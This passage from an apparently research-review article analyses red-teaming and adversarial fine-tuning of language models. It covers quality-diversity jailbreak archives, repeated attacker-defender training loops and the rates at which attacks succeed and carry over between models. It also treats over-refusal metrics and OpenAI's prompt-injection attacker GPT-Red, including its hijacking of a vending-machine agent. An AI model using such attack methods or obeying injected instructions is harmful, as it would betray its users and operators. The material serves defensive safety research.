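In the replay test, GPT-4 rated one of the 300 prompts as still successful, and Llama Guard rated two as successful. In the re-attack test, about 39 of the 100 cells ended with a successful prompt.

### Why the two tests give such different answers

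Part of the difference comes from how closely the test prompts resembled the training prompts. For every held-out prompt, the training data contained 12 prompts from the same cell, all by the same mutator working from the same handwritten examples. Splitting the data by archive makes it harder for the model to pass by memorising, because the test prompts come from separate runs, but they are still new wordings of combinations seen in training. Testing whether the training carries over to an unfamiliar attack style would require training on nine styles and testing on the tenth.

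The number of attempts also matters. The replay test uses a fixed set of old prompts, while the re-attack test lets the search try hundreds of new prompts per cell and keep the best. Assume again that the search makes 243 independent attempts per cell. If the fine-tuned model failed on one attempt in 300, as it did in the replay test, the share of cells with at least one success would be

1 − (299/300)^243 ≈ 0.56.

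So the search could get from 0.3% back to 39% just by making enough attempts, without discovering a new kind of attack.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how misleading old prompts can be. Samvelyan and colleagues took the archives they had built for each target and tried them on other models. They counted a prompt as successful if Llama Guard rated any of four responses unsafe. Llama 2-chat 7B, without any extra training, did as follows:

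| Prompts found by attacking | Success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 3% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% |
| Llama 2-chat 7B itself | 95% |

A search aimed at Llama 2-chat 7B itself filled nearly the whole grid, although the model would have seemed almost perfectly safe if tested only with the prompts for Mistral and Vicuna.

The comparison with the replay test isn't exact, because the search never selected the Mistral and Vicuna prompts for working on Llama 2-chat 7B. The replay prompts had worked on that model before the training, so the fall to 0.3% is a real improvement, and a developer needs to know that the fix worked on the failures it was meant for. But people who want to misuse a model can also write new prompts, so a developer needs the re-attack test to judge whether the model has become robust.

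Even the 39% depends on the search, since a longer run or a different method might have found more successes. But some of the 39 successes may be the judge's mistakes, which make up a larger share of the total when real successes are rare.

### How a system prompt compares

A developer could have gotten much of this improvement without any training by using Llama 2-chat 7B's original system prompt, which asks for safe as well as helpful answers. With that prompt, the search's success rate was 51% by GPT-4's rating. This result can be compared with the re-attack test because the search ran against the model with the system prompt already in place.

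Because archive success rates depend so heavily on the number of attempts, it helps to convert them with the formula above. If s is the share of cells with a success, the failure rate per attempt is

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/243).

| Version of Llama 2-chat 7B | Cells with a success | Implied failure rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no system prompt | 92% | 1.0% |
| With a system prompt that asks for helpfulness | 82% | 0.7% |
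| With a system prompt that asks for safety and helpfulness | 51% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned on 12 archives | 39% | 0.2% |

The last column relies on the same crude assumptions as before, so only its rough proportions are meaningful. They suggest that the fine-tuning made successful attacks about five times rarer, and that the safety-minded system prompt made them three to four times rarer.

The fine-tuned model's lead is therefore modest. Meta dropped the system prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions, and the researchers didn't measure whether fine-tuning does the same. If it does, the fine-tuned model's lower attack success rate is not clearly an improvement over the system prompt.

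The system prompt looks weaker by Llama Guard's rating, under which the search's success rate is 74%. The paper doesn't report how well the two defences work together.

### Side effects of the training

Samvelyan and colleagues checked several other measures before and after the fine-tuning:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
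| Safety score from a reward model | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the training did no general damage. They also show that the model doesn't pass safety tests simply by refusing everything, because it would then fail both benchmarks.

The reward-model scores come from models that Meta had trained to rate responses, applied here to two collections of prompts from Anthropic. The safety score rose slightly, even though Llama 2-chat's original training had already used the collection on which it was measured. The helpfulness score fell by about 1%, which Samvelyan and colleagues attribute to training only on adversarial prompts. They expect that mixing in ordinary helpful examples would remove the drop, but left this for future work.

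The PAIR result is the only one that tests the training against a different attack method, and Samvelyan and colleagues take it as a sign that the training also protects against unfamiliar attacks. The result is encouraging, but PAIR was a weak attack. In their earlier comparison, only 14 of its 2,000 prompts succeeded, covering 11 of the 100 behaviours. The 14% seems to be those 14 successes divided by the 100 behaviours, so the training apparently removed a few successes that were already rare. PAIR also resembles Rainbow Teaming, since both used the same mutator model and both rewrite whole prompts in ordinary language. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers ran PAIR again on the fine-tuned model or reused its old prompts. If they reused them, this is another replay test.

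### Whether the variety of the training data mattered

The experiment compares the fine-tuned model only with the original, so it can't show that quality-diversity search was necessary. The researchers didn't train another copy of the model on 1,200 attacks in a single style, or on 1,200 harmful requests written by people. If such a copy had also held the new search to about 40%, data that is much easier to collect would have worked as well.

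The closest thing to this missing comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, who didn't use an archive but did compare training data from several attackers. Their target was Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. They collected 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers, all based on the small language model GPT-2:

- One attacker imitated five example prompts that it received each time.
- Another had learned from a collection of about 3,000 harmful prompts.
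- Three used reinforcement learning of some kind: REINFORCE, a version with rewards for novelty, and a GFlowNet.
- The last was a two-stage GFlowNet. The researchers collected the successful prompts that had come up during GFlowNet training, then trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate all of them equally.

For each set of prompts, the target wrote its own refusals under instruction, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of it on them. They then attacked every copy with prompts from every attacker and rated the responses with Llama Guard. The table shows the results for the three attackers that best separate the copies, averaged over five runs:

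| Source of the training prompts | Imitation of five examples | GFlowNet | Two-stage GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.3% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Imitation of five examples | 15.2% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| Collection of harmful prompts | 18.5% | 11.9% | 92.3% |
| REINFORCE | 17.2% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| GFlowNet | 17.7% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| Two-stage GFlowNet | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The REINFORCE row is a control for variety. Its prompts succeeded against the original target 98% of the time but were almost identical. The two-stage GFlowNet's prompts were varied and succeeded 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on the REINFORCE prompts barely lowered any of the three attackers' success rates, while fine-tuning on the same number of GFlowNet prompts cut every rate by at least a factor of ten.

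The last column favours the varied data, because the copy in the bottom row was trained on prompts from the same attacker that tested it. The first column is fairer, because both copies were tested on prompts from a third attacker. Their success rate was 17.2% after training on the REINFORCE prompts and 1.7% after training on the varied ones.

Variety alone was not enough. The ordinary GFlowNet's prompts were varied too, but only about 12% of them worked on the target. Training on them left the success rate of the GFlowNet's own attacks almost unchanged, at 11.1%. The target had already responded safely to most of those prompts, so training it to refuse them added little. Similarly, Yun and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on data from two weak attackers mostly blocked only about half of the attacks they faced, which they attributed to a lack of effective prompts. A Rainbow Teaming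 archive should do well on both counts, because its prompts cover many combinations and most of the prompts work.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues also shows how a replay test can mislead. The REINFORCE prompts succeeded 98% of the time on the original model but 0% of the time on every fine-tuned copy, whatever data the copy had trained on. They also scored 0% on Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a later version of the same model that had never trained on any of these attacks. The prompts contained only one attack, and almost any change to the target was enough to break it. The two-stage GFlowNet's prompts still worked on that later version 77% of the time. A developer who replayed only the REINFORCE prompts would have judged every copy equally safe.

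These comparisons don't settle the question for archives. A thousand copies of one prompt is extremely narrow data. A developer would more likely have a thousand different requests in one or two styles, which might work much better. Lee and colleagues also tested with attackers trained against the original model, so their figures correspond to the replay test. A new attacker trained against the best fine-tuned copy would probably succeed more than 3.8% of the time.

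Two later archive-based methods could have tested this directly, but the main experiments in both papers cover only the attack, not fine-tuning. *RainbowPlus* produces thousands of prompts per run, enough to train one model on a full grid and another on the same number of prompts from a few cells. Wang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning models on the failures their method finds before releasing them.

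More varied data can make a model less safe, at least in ordinary fine-tuning. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) tested models with jailbreak prompts after fine-tuning them on general text from one or several other language models. Less varied data increased the risk of harmful responses from a small Llama model, but more varied data increased it for a 70-billion-parameter model. The data had nothing to do with refusals, so this result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues. But it suggests that findings about data variety on 2- or 7-billion-parameter models may not hold for larger ones.

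### Refusing too much

Over-refusal, also known as false refusal, means refusing a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the example of asking how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta calls such requests borderline prompts.

The training data in the Rainbow Teaming experiment could easily teach a model to refuse harmless prompts, because every example ended in a refusal. The harmful prompts used role play, slang, hypotheticals and appeals to emotion, which many harmless prompts also use. The data had no examples of answering a harmless hypothetical, so the model could have reduced its errors partly by refusing hypotheticals in general.

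The trivia archive offers a harmless parallel. Suppose a model keeps naming the highest mountain when asked for the second-highest, and a developer fine-tunes it only on corrected answers to questions about second place. The model might learn to read such questions more carefully. Or it might learn to name the runner-up whenever a question mentions mountains, and answer "Mount Kenya" when someone asks for the highest mountain in Africa. More test questions about second place would not reveal this mistake. The developer would have to include questions about first place in both the training data and the test.

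GSM8K and MMLU don't test for over-refusal, because few of their questions sound like requests for something dangerous. The helpfulness score doesn't either, because it averages over general requests and could hide a fault confined to borderline ones. The Rainbow Teaming paper's abstract states that the training improves safety without sacrificing general performance or helpfulness. The measurements support this for ordinary use but don't cover borderline requests. Lee and colleagues' safest copy stayed within about one percentage point of the original on six general benchmarks, but they didn't test for over-refusal either.

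*Think Before Refusal* (2025), a paper on reducing false refusals, describes a training set of 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests include a rationale, which a comparison set omits. Harmful requests make up 10% of the training set, compared with 100% in the Rainbow Teaming experiment. Adding about 10,800 ordinary instructions to the 1,200 archive prompts would produce the same 10% share. That might well preserve helpfulness, but it could also weaken the protection, and the size of that trade-off is unknown.

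### What Meta did with Llama 3

Meta used Rainbow Teaming in training its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists it as one of several techniques for generating additional adversarial examples. The others include prompting a model with carefully written instructions and altering existing prompts to reflect new kinds of attack.

These examples supplemented the work of people at outside vendors, who supplied most of the data for safety fine-tuning. Meta found that the quality of the data mattered more than the quantity. The human data contained errors and inconsistencies, especially where the safety rules were subtle, so Meta built AI tools to help check it. Meta used the generated prompts to improve quality and coverage, which fits Samvelyan and colleagues' view that their archives complement prompts written by people.

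Meta's recipe also includes the safeguards against over-refusal that the Rainbow Teaming experiment lacks. Meta mixed the adversarial prompts with general helpfulness data and borderline prompts that the model should answer, using a higher proportion of borderline prompts for the more difficult kinds of risk. It then tracked the violation rate (how often the model breaks a safety policy) together with the false refusal rate (how often the model refuses a harmless prompt).

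Meta tried many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data and found that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach similar safety. The larger models were also better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. If the same holds for training on archives, a model larger than Llama 2-chat 7B might gain as much robustness with fewer false refusals. Meta also found that safety training in English doesn't readily carry over to other languages, so training on an archive of English prompts may offer limited protection in those languages.

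The report is good evidence that a major developer found Rainbow Teaming worth using, but it doesn't show how much the method contributed. The section on safety fine-tuning doesn't say what share of the data came from archives or compare a model trained with that data to one trained without it. The safety benchmarks are internal to Meta, which acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the results.

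Later attacks show that many adversarial prompts still worked after the complete recipe. *RainbowPlus* runs against Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models the report covers, collected about 8,100 prompts each on average. Llama Guard 3 rated between 70% and 76% of them successful, depending on the prompts that the search started from. The attackers trained by Wang and colleagues also filled nearly all of their grid on this model. There is no version of the model trained without archive data to compare against, so we can't tell whether training on that data reduced what these searches found.

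## What happens when attack and training are repeated

After one round of fine-tuning, a new search still found successful prompts for 39 of the 100 cells. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of training on the new prompts and searching again to make the model more robust, but they did not run any. Other researchers have since repeated attack and training many times, but mostly with trained attackers instead of archives, and almost nobody has tested whether an archive helps. Repetition usually made the models harder to attack, though it often added less than the headline figures suggest.

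### The loop as an algorithm and as a game

With an archive, the repeated procedure would go as follows:

1. Run the search against the current model and save the archive.
2. Pair each successful prompt with a safe refusal.
3. Add ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
4. Fine-tune the model on this data.
5. Run the search against the new model. If it finds too many successes, go back to step 2 with the new archive.

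The re-attack test at the end of each round (step 5) also supplies the training data for the next, but it finds fewer successful prompts as the model improves. The 12 training archives in the original experiment held about 1,100 successful prompts, whereas 12 searches against the fine-tuned model would yield about 470. Each search takes around two days on a large cluster, so a new round would need as much computing time as the one before and produce less data.

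The loop can also be written as a minimax problem. Let f_θ(x) be the harmfulness of the response to prompt x from a model with weights θ, and let d(x) be the prompt's cell. Leaving helpfulness aside, the developer wants to solve

min over θ of Σ_z max { f_θ(x) : d(x) = z }.

The search approximates the inner maximum by looking for the worst prompt in each cell z, and the fine-tuning approximates the outer minimum. Without a grid, a single maximum over all prompts replaces the sum, so an attacker that has found the worst failure gains nothing by looking for others.

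*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of this game in which a reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The paper proves that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, every response scores at least zero, which counts as safe.

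A plain refusal scores zero, so the defender could get an average of zero by refusing everything, and its average at equilibrium can't be lower than that. If the response to any prompt scored below the equilibrium average, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

This guarantee holds only if the training converges, the attacker can find every prompt and the reward model recognises harm correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact convergence is hard to achieve in practice. A model that refused every request would also meet the guarantee.

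Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and defender shouldn't have exactly opposite goals. If the attacker is rewarded whenever the defender does badly, it can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

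### Three ways the loop can fail

Later rounds of fine-tuning can undo earlier fixes because every round changes the same weights. For example, if the third round's data consists mostly of role-play prompts, the training may make the model less likely to refuse the misspelled prompts it learned to refuse in the first round.

Repeated rounds can also form a cycle, in which fixing one attack reopens another. For example, a model trained only on questions about the second-highest mountain may start to give that answer whenever a question mentions mountains. The next search finds that the model now gets questions about the highest mountain wrong, and training on those alone brings back the original mistake of always naming the highest. The model would pass a replay test of each round's attacks after training on them, but it would not improve overall.

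The attacker can end up using only a few kinds of attack. The defender then learns to block those, the attacker's success rate falls, and the developer may conclude that the model is safe even though most kinds of attack were never tried.

Including the archives from all earlier rounds in each round's training data could counter forgetting and cycling, because the model has to keep handling the old prompts while it learns the new ones. In the mountain example, it would see questions about first and second place together, and could get both right only by reading them properly. Game theorists study a similar idea, fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's whole history instead of the latest move. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

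The drawback of keeping every adversarial prompt is that each one adds a refusal to the training data. To hold adversarial prompts at 10% of that data, a developer with five rounds of 1,200 prompts would need 54,000 ordinary examples.

Old archives can't prevent narrowing, since they contain only what earlier searches found. The grid might help, because each new search has to work on the same list of harms and styles. But one trick can still fill many cells if nothing checks that the prompts match their labels.

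### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run several rounds of search and fine-tuning with a quality-diversity archive. The closest is *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), which describes a loop for models that take images as well as text. In each generation, an evolutionary search attacks the current model and adds the successful attacks to a growing archive. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the archived attacks and harmless data.

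This keeps old attacks in the training data, consistent with the argument about forgetting and cycling. However, the archive accepts any attack that meets the definition of success and doesn't reserve a place for each combination of features, so one kind of attack could dominate it.

Loops without a grid are more common. *SEAS* (2024), an early example, updated both an attacker and its target over three rounds, after which the target's security level was comparable to GPT-4's.

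### How much a learning attacker adds

The most informative experiments compare a defender trained against a learning attacker with one trained against an attacker that stays the same. Paulus and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in both roles. The attacker rewrote harmful and harmless requests, the defender answered, and both models kept learning for up to 1,000 steps. In the control version, the attacker learned only to write in the right format. The table shows attack success rates on three existing sets of adversarial prompts. All the training requests came from WildJailbreak too, but from its plain requests and not from the adversarial ones in the test:

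| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Trained against a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Trained against a learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Training against the fixed attacker produced between 82% and 99% of the total improvement, depending on the benchmark, so most of the gain came from training on a steady supply of rewritten requests. The learning attacker halved the failures that remained on WildJailbreak and cut them by about a third on the Do Anything Now prompts.

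Paulus and colleagues also ran new attacks against the finished defender. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and the rate for GCG, a type of attack that the training never covered, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. These results are better evidence of robustness than the benchmarks because they come from attacking the defender again with unfamiliar methods.

The results were worse on Llama 3.1 8B. Training only reduced the success rate of Do Anything Now prompts from 49.3% to 42.0%. The model also went from answering 98.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts to answering 69.9%, so some of its added safety on other tests may have come from refusing too much.

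Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with a single model that plays both attacker and defender. They tested Qwen2.5-14B on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. The attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original model, 50.5% after training against a static set of attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. On the Do Anything Now prompts, the success rate was about 10% after either kind of training.

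The self-play model also resisted new attacks better than the original. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The self-play training used single exchanges, which probably explains why it helped less against X-Teaming.

#### Distinct rounds of attack and training

These two experiments update the models continuously. Active Attacks, the method of Yun and colleagues, works in rounds, which is closer to the loop above. In each round, the researchers train an attacker, save its successful prompts and fine-tune the target on all the prompts saved so far. They then reset the attacker to its untrained state for the next round. After the last round, they train a new attacker to imitate the prompts from every round, then fine-tune the final model on 1,024 prompts the new attacker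 generates.

They tested this on four targets with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using attack prompts from all the methods they compared. On average, the fine-tuned targets blocked 99.7% of the prompts, compared with 91.0% when the attacker, also a GFlowNet, had trained against a fixed target. Both attackers made the same number of queries. The intermediate fine-tuning added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training.

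The difference was clearer when each method attacked a model trained on the other's data. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's data, while the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model trained on data from Active Attacks.

These results strongly support repeating attack and training, but the intermediate fine-tuning and the resets were tested together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The test prompts also came from attackers trained before the final fine-tuning, so the test is closer to replaying old attacks than to attacking the final model anew.

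The experiment also complicates the case for archives. Active Attacks has no feature grid. Its attacks vary because old ones stop working, which pushes each new attacker to look elsewhere. If repetition produces variety in this way, a grid may add less to a repeated loop than to a single search. Yun and colleagues found that variety grew over five rounds and then levelled off. That could mean that few kinds of failure remained, or that this attacker couldn't find the others. A search that tried every cell of a grid would help to tell these apart, though an empty cell wouldn't prove that there was no failure to find.

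Yun and colleagues collected the pooled prompts by attacking a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used them to fine-tune nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. Those models blocked between 97.5% and 99.4% of the test prompts. This suggests that a developer could run the search on a small model and reuse the data to train other models, which would matter a great deal for a method that needs as much compute as Rainbow Teaming.

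### Whether the attacker narrows

If retraining the target pushes the attacker toward new attacks, repeating the loop should keep the attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed model used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

Tava found the opposite, although the target in that experiment was also changing. The experiment ran for 12 rounds, each with two updates to the attacker and one to the target, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The table shows how varied the attacks on a given request were, relative to the untrained attacker's:

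| After round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

In two of the runs, variety at first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value within two attacker updates. Researchers who stopped early could easily have concluded that narrowing wasn't a problem.

The target also failed to keep up with the attacker, even though it kept training on successful attacks. The attacker's typical success rate against the current target rose from about 4% in its first three updates to 40% in its last three. Each of the target's updates used at most 64 successful attacks, which may have been too few. Repeating attack and training therefore doesn't guarantee progress for the defender. Because the experiment didn't include a fixed target for comparison, it's unclear whether retraining the target slowed the narrowing or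 made it worse.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Liu and colleagues' attacker wrote private reasoning before each attack. When they removed this step, self-play produced the least varied attacks of any version they compared, so a changing target is not enough on its own. Tava also trained the same attacker throughout, whereas Yun and colleagues reset theirs every round. A reset attacker may narrow again each round, but possibly onto different attacks, and the pooled data keeps the results of every round. Saving an archive from each round would have the same advantage.

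It is less clear how much narrowing harms the defender. On Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues' self-play without private reasoning still lowered the success rate on WildJailbreak to 30.8%, close to the 27.2% with reasoning and far below the 51.4% from static attacks. None of these versions had the main version's extra training on ordinary conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the version without reasoning answered only 53% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Narrow attacks may teach a model to refuse without teaching it which requests to refuse, although the lack of reasoning could also have made the defender worse at distinguishing them.

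Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker from narrowing its range of attacks. A bonus for less predictable wording increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other method kept the wording varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged. They concluded that training needs to measure variety in strategy rather than wording, and suggested rewarding attacks whose strategy differs from earlier ones.

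A grid with an attack-style axis provides such a measure. *EliteReplay* (2026), a paper from outside safety research, describes using search to collect correct solutions that take different approaches to the same question, then replaying them while a model trains by reinforcement learning so that the model keeps its variety of approaches. An attacker could use the grid in the same way, by replaying the elites of a Rainbow Teaming archive, with attack styles in place of solution approaches.

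An archive could also provide a strong starting attacker, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found to be important. When they began with an untrained attacker, the defender quickly learned to block its weak attacks and then had little to learn from. The final attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 32.1% with the untrained attacker and 21.8% with one trained beforehand. Runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points for the untrained start, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

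### Whether earlier fixes last

A developer can check for forgetting and cycling by saving every version of both models and testing each attacker against each defender. If the defender is forgetting, an old attacker will start to succeed again against a newer defender. The position paper *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) recommends also using this table of results during training, so that neither side adapts to a single opponent.

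*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) reports a cross-test of this kind for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker, so there was no sign of cycling between the stages tested. The corner values were:

| | Original defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Initial attacker | 55.81% | lower than 55.81% |
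| Final attacker | 92.59% | 49.82% |

The final defender is much better than the original, because it stops about half of the attacks by an attacker that almost always beat the original. But the attack success rate between opponents from the same stage fell by only six points, from 55.81% to 49.82%, because the attacker had improved almost as much. The success rate during training is therefore a poor measure of progress. It can stay flat while both sides improve, and it can fall because the attacker stopped improving.

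Paulus and colleagues found indirect evidence that drawing on earlier versions of the models helps. They generated prompts and responses during training with a running average of each model's recent versions. When they used only the newest versions, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak ended at 49.5% instead of 8.5%, a much larger increase than freezing the attacker caused. They suggest that the newest model can overfit to recent changes and that averaging reduces this.

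An average of recent weights can steady the training, but unlike an archive, it can't bring back a particular attack from many rounds ago. Yun and colleagues keep old prompts and pool them to avoid bias from the order of the updates, but their main experiments don't include a version trained only on the latest round. So the case for keeping old archives still rests mainly on the theoretical argument.

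### Errors in the reward model, and a comparison with archive data

Repeated training can also reinforce a reward model's mistakes. Many developers train language models on a reward model's scores. If the reward model gives a harmful response a high score, further training makes that response more likely, no matter how many attacks the search finds.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for failures of the reward model as well as the language model. It first fine-tunes the reward model to correctly score the harmful responses that model had missed, then uses the corrected scores to train the language model. An archive search will also keep missing a kind of harm that its judge fails to detect, however many times the loop is repeated.

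ARES builds each attack from lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics. When an attack succeeds, ARES raises the chance of choosing the same items again by up to 40%, before capping and rescaling the probabilities. Rainbow Teaming instead favours cells where attacks have failed so far.

In Liang and colleagues' test on Qwen3-1.7B, attacks exposed failures 63.5% of the time before the repair and 4.3% afterwards. Like the Rainbow Teaming experiment, this test included only one round of training, followed by a second attack. They argue that trying to remove the remaining failures would make the model refuse too much. That is plausible, since the share of harmless test prompts refused had already risen from 7% to 10%, but measuring the trade-off would require a second repair.

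The 4.3% is a share of attempts, while Rainbow Teaming's 39% is a share of cells. With 243 independent attempts per cell, a 4.3% failure rate would leave practically every cell with at least one successful attack. The two experiments also used different models, attacks and judges, so the figures don't show which method made its model safer.

More useful for judging archives is a comparison of training data. Liang and colleagues collected 3,000 successful prompts with each of several methods, including Ferret, which uses an archive. They trained a copy of the language model on each set and left the reward model unrepaired:

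| Source of the prompts | Safe responses on StrongREJECT | Safe responses on HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 90% | 82% | 13% |
| ARES | 94% | 86% | 9% |

StrongREJECT is another benchmark of harmful requests. The data from the archive method was slightly worse in every column, so getting variety from a grid has no obvious advantage over getting it from structured lists. ARES's developers ran the comparison, and four-point differences could depend on how carefully they set up each method.

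The ARES paper also tested a version that chose every ingredient with equal probability, instead of favouring those that had worked. After the full repair, 88% of responses on HarmBench were safe with this version, compared with 95% with the original. This is some evidence against spreading effort evenly, but such benchmarks average over many requests and so give most weight to common failures. Spreading effort evenly should matter more for rare failures, which would barely change these scores.

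### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied repeated attack and training to its commercial models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest training runs of this kind. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for.

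OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning against varied defender models, which were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Each training scenario specified which material GPT-Red could change and what counted as a success. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions in training each production model since GPT-5.3, so attack and training were repeated across several generations of models as well as within GPT-Red's own training.

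On a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI reports large improvements in GPT-5.6 Sol:

- On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, the model failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.
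- An early version of GPT-Red had discovered attacks that imitate the agent's own reasoning. These succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.
- GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time.

The last figure is the most impressive, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the figure measures resistance to an attacker GPT-5.6 was trained against. GPT-Red can still adjust its attacks to the responses it gets, but a version retrained against GPT-5.6 might succeed considerably more often. Even at a 0.05% success rate, an attacker who can make thousands of attempts may well get through.

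OpenAI says the model's general capabilities were unaffected and that it ran targeted tests for over-refusal, but gives no figures for these. It doesn't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red, so other changes between the models may account for some of the improvement. Still, the steady fall in GPT-Red's success rate over successive models is good evidence that this kind of training can work at the scale of a leading developer.

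OpenAI mentions no archive or feature grid. Its written scenarios resemble one axis of a grid because they fix in advance the situations that the attacker must work in. Otherwise, OpenAI relies on varied and improving defenders to force GPT-Red to find new attacks, much as Yun and colleagues do with small models.

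## Failures that the grid does not reach

Suppose a search has found a successful prompt for every cell of a ten-by-ten grid of risk categories and attack styles. If someone adds a third feature with ten values, such as the language of the prompt, the grid grows to 1,000 cells. Each stored prompt is in one language, so the 100 prompts still fill only 100 cells. Coverage drops from 100% to 10%, although the archive and the target have not changed. A fourth feature with ten values would lower it to 1%.

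The target may resist some or all of the attacks that belong in the 900 empty cells. But if it fails there as often as it did in the cells the search tried, the archive has missed 90% of the cells that contain failures. The archive may also have sampled the new axis very poorly, because all 100 prompts could be in English.

The four-cell trivia archive that illustrated MAP-Elites has this problem. Every cell has an elite, but all four questions are about second place. A developer would learn that the model confuses the runner-up with the winner, but not whether it also gets dates wrong, because the archive's features don't include the source of the difficulty.

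### What an archive leaves out of its own cells

An archive that keeps one prompt per cell also misses failures inside the grid. The full results of the transfer test by Samvelyan and colleagues, in which they tried each model's archive on the other models and on GPT-4o, give an idea of how many (success rates by Llama Guard):

| Prompts found by attacking | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | GPT-4o |
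|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

All the archives use the same 100 cells. The search against Mistral found about 96 prompts that work on Mistral. The archives from the other three models, one per model, contain another 64, 82 and 93 that also work on it, or 239 in total. Unless many of these are duplicates, Mistral's own archive holds fewer than three in ten of the Mistral failures that the four searches found. *RainbowPlus* also suggests that keeping one prompt per cell misses many failures, since it stored thousands of prompts in a grid where Rainbow Teaming keeps 100.

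The rows of the table show how much an archive's success on other models depends on the model it came from. On average, a prompt's success rate on a new model is about half its rate on the original, but individual figures range from 1% (Mistral to Llama 2) to 93% (Vicuna to Mistral). Prompts from the two Llama models succeeded on 59% and 65% of attempts against other models, compared with 22% for Mistral's prompts and 38% for Vicuna's. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better from safer models to less safe ones than the reverse.

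A likely reason is that simple prompts are enough to fill the grid when the target is easy to attack. After that, a new prompt enters the grid only if it draws a worse response, so an attack that would also work on a tougher model has no advantage. Attacks don't necessarily transfer between related models either. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, yet prompts found against it almost never work on Llama 2-chat.

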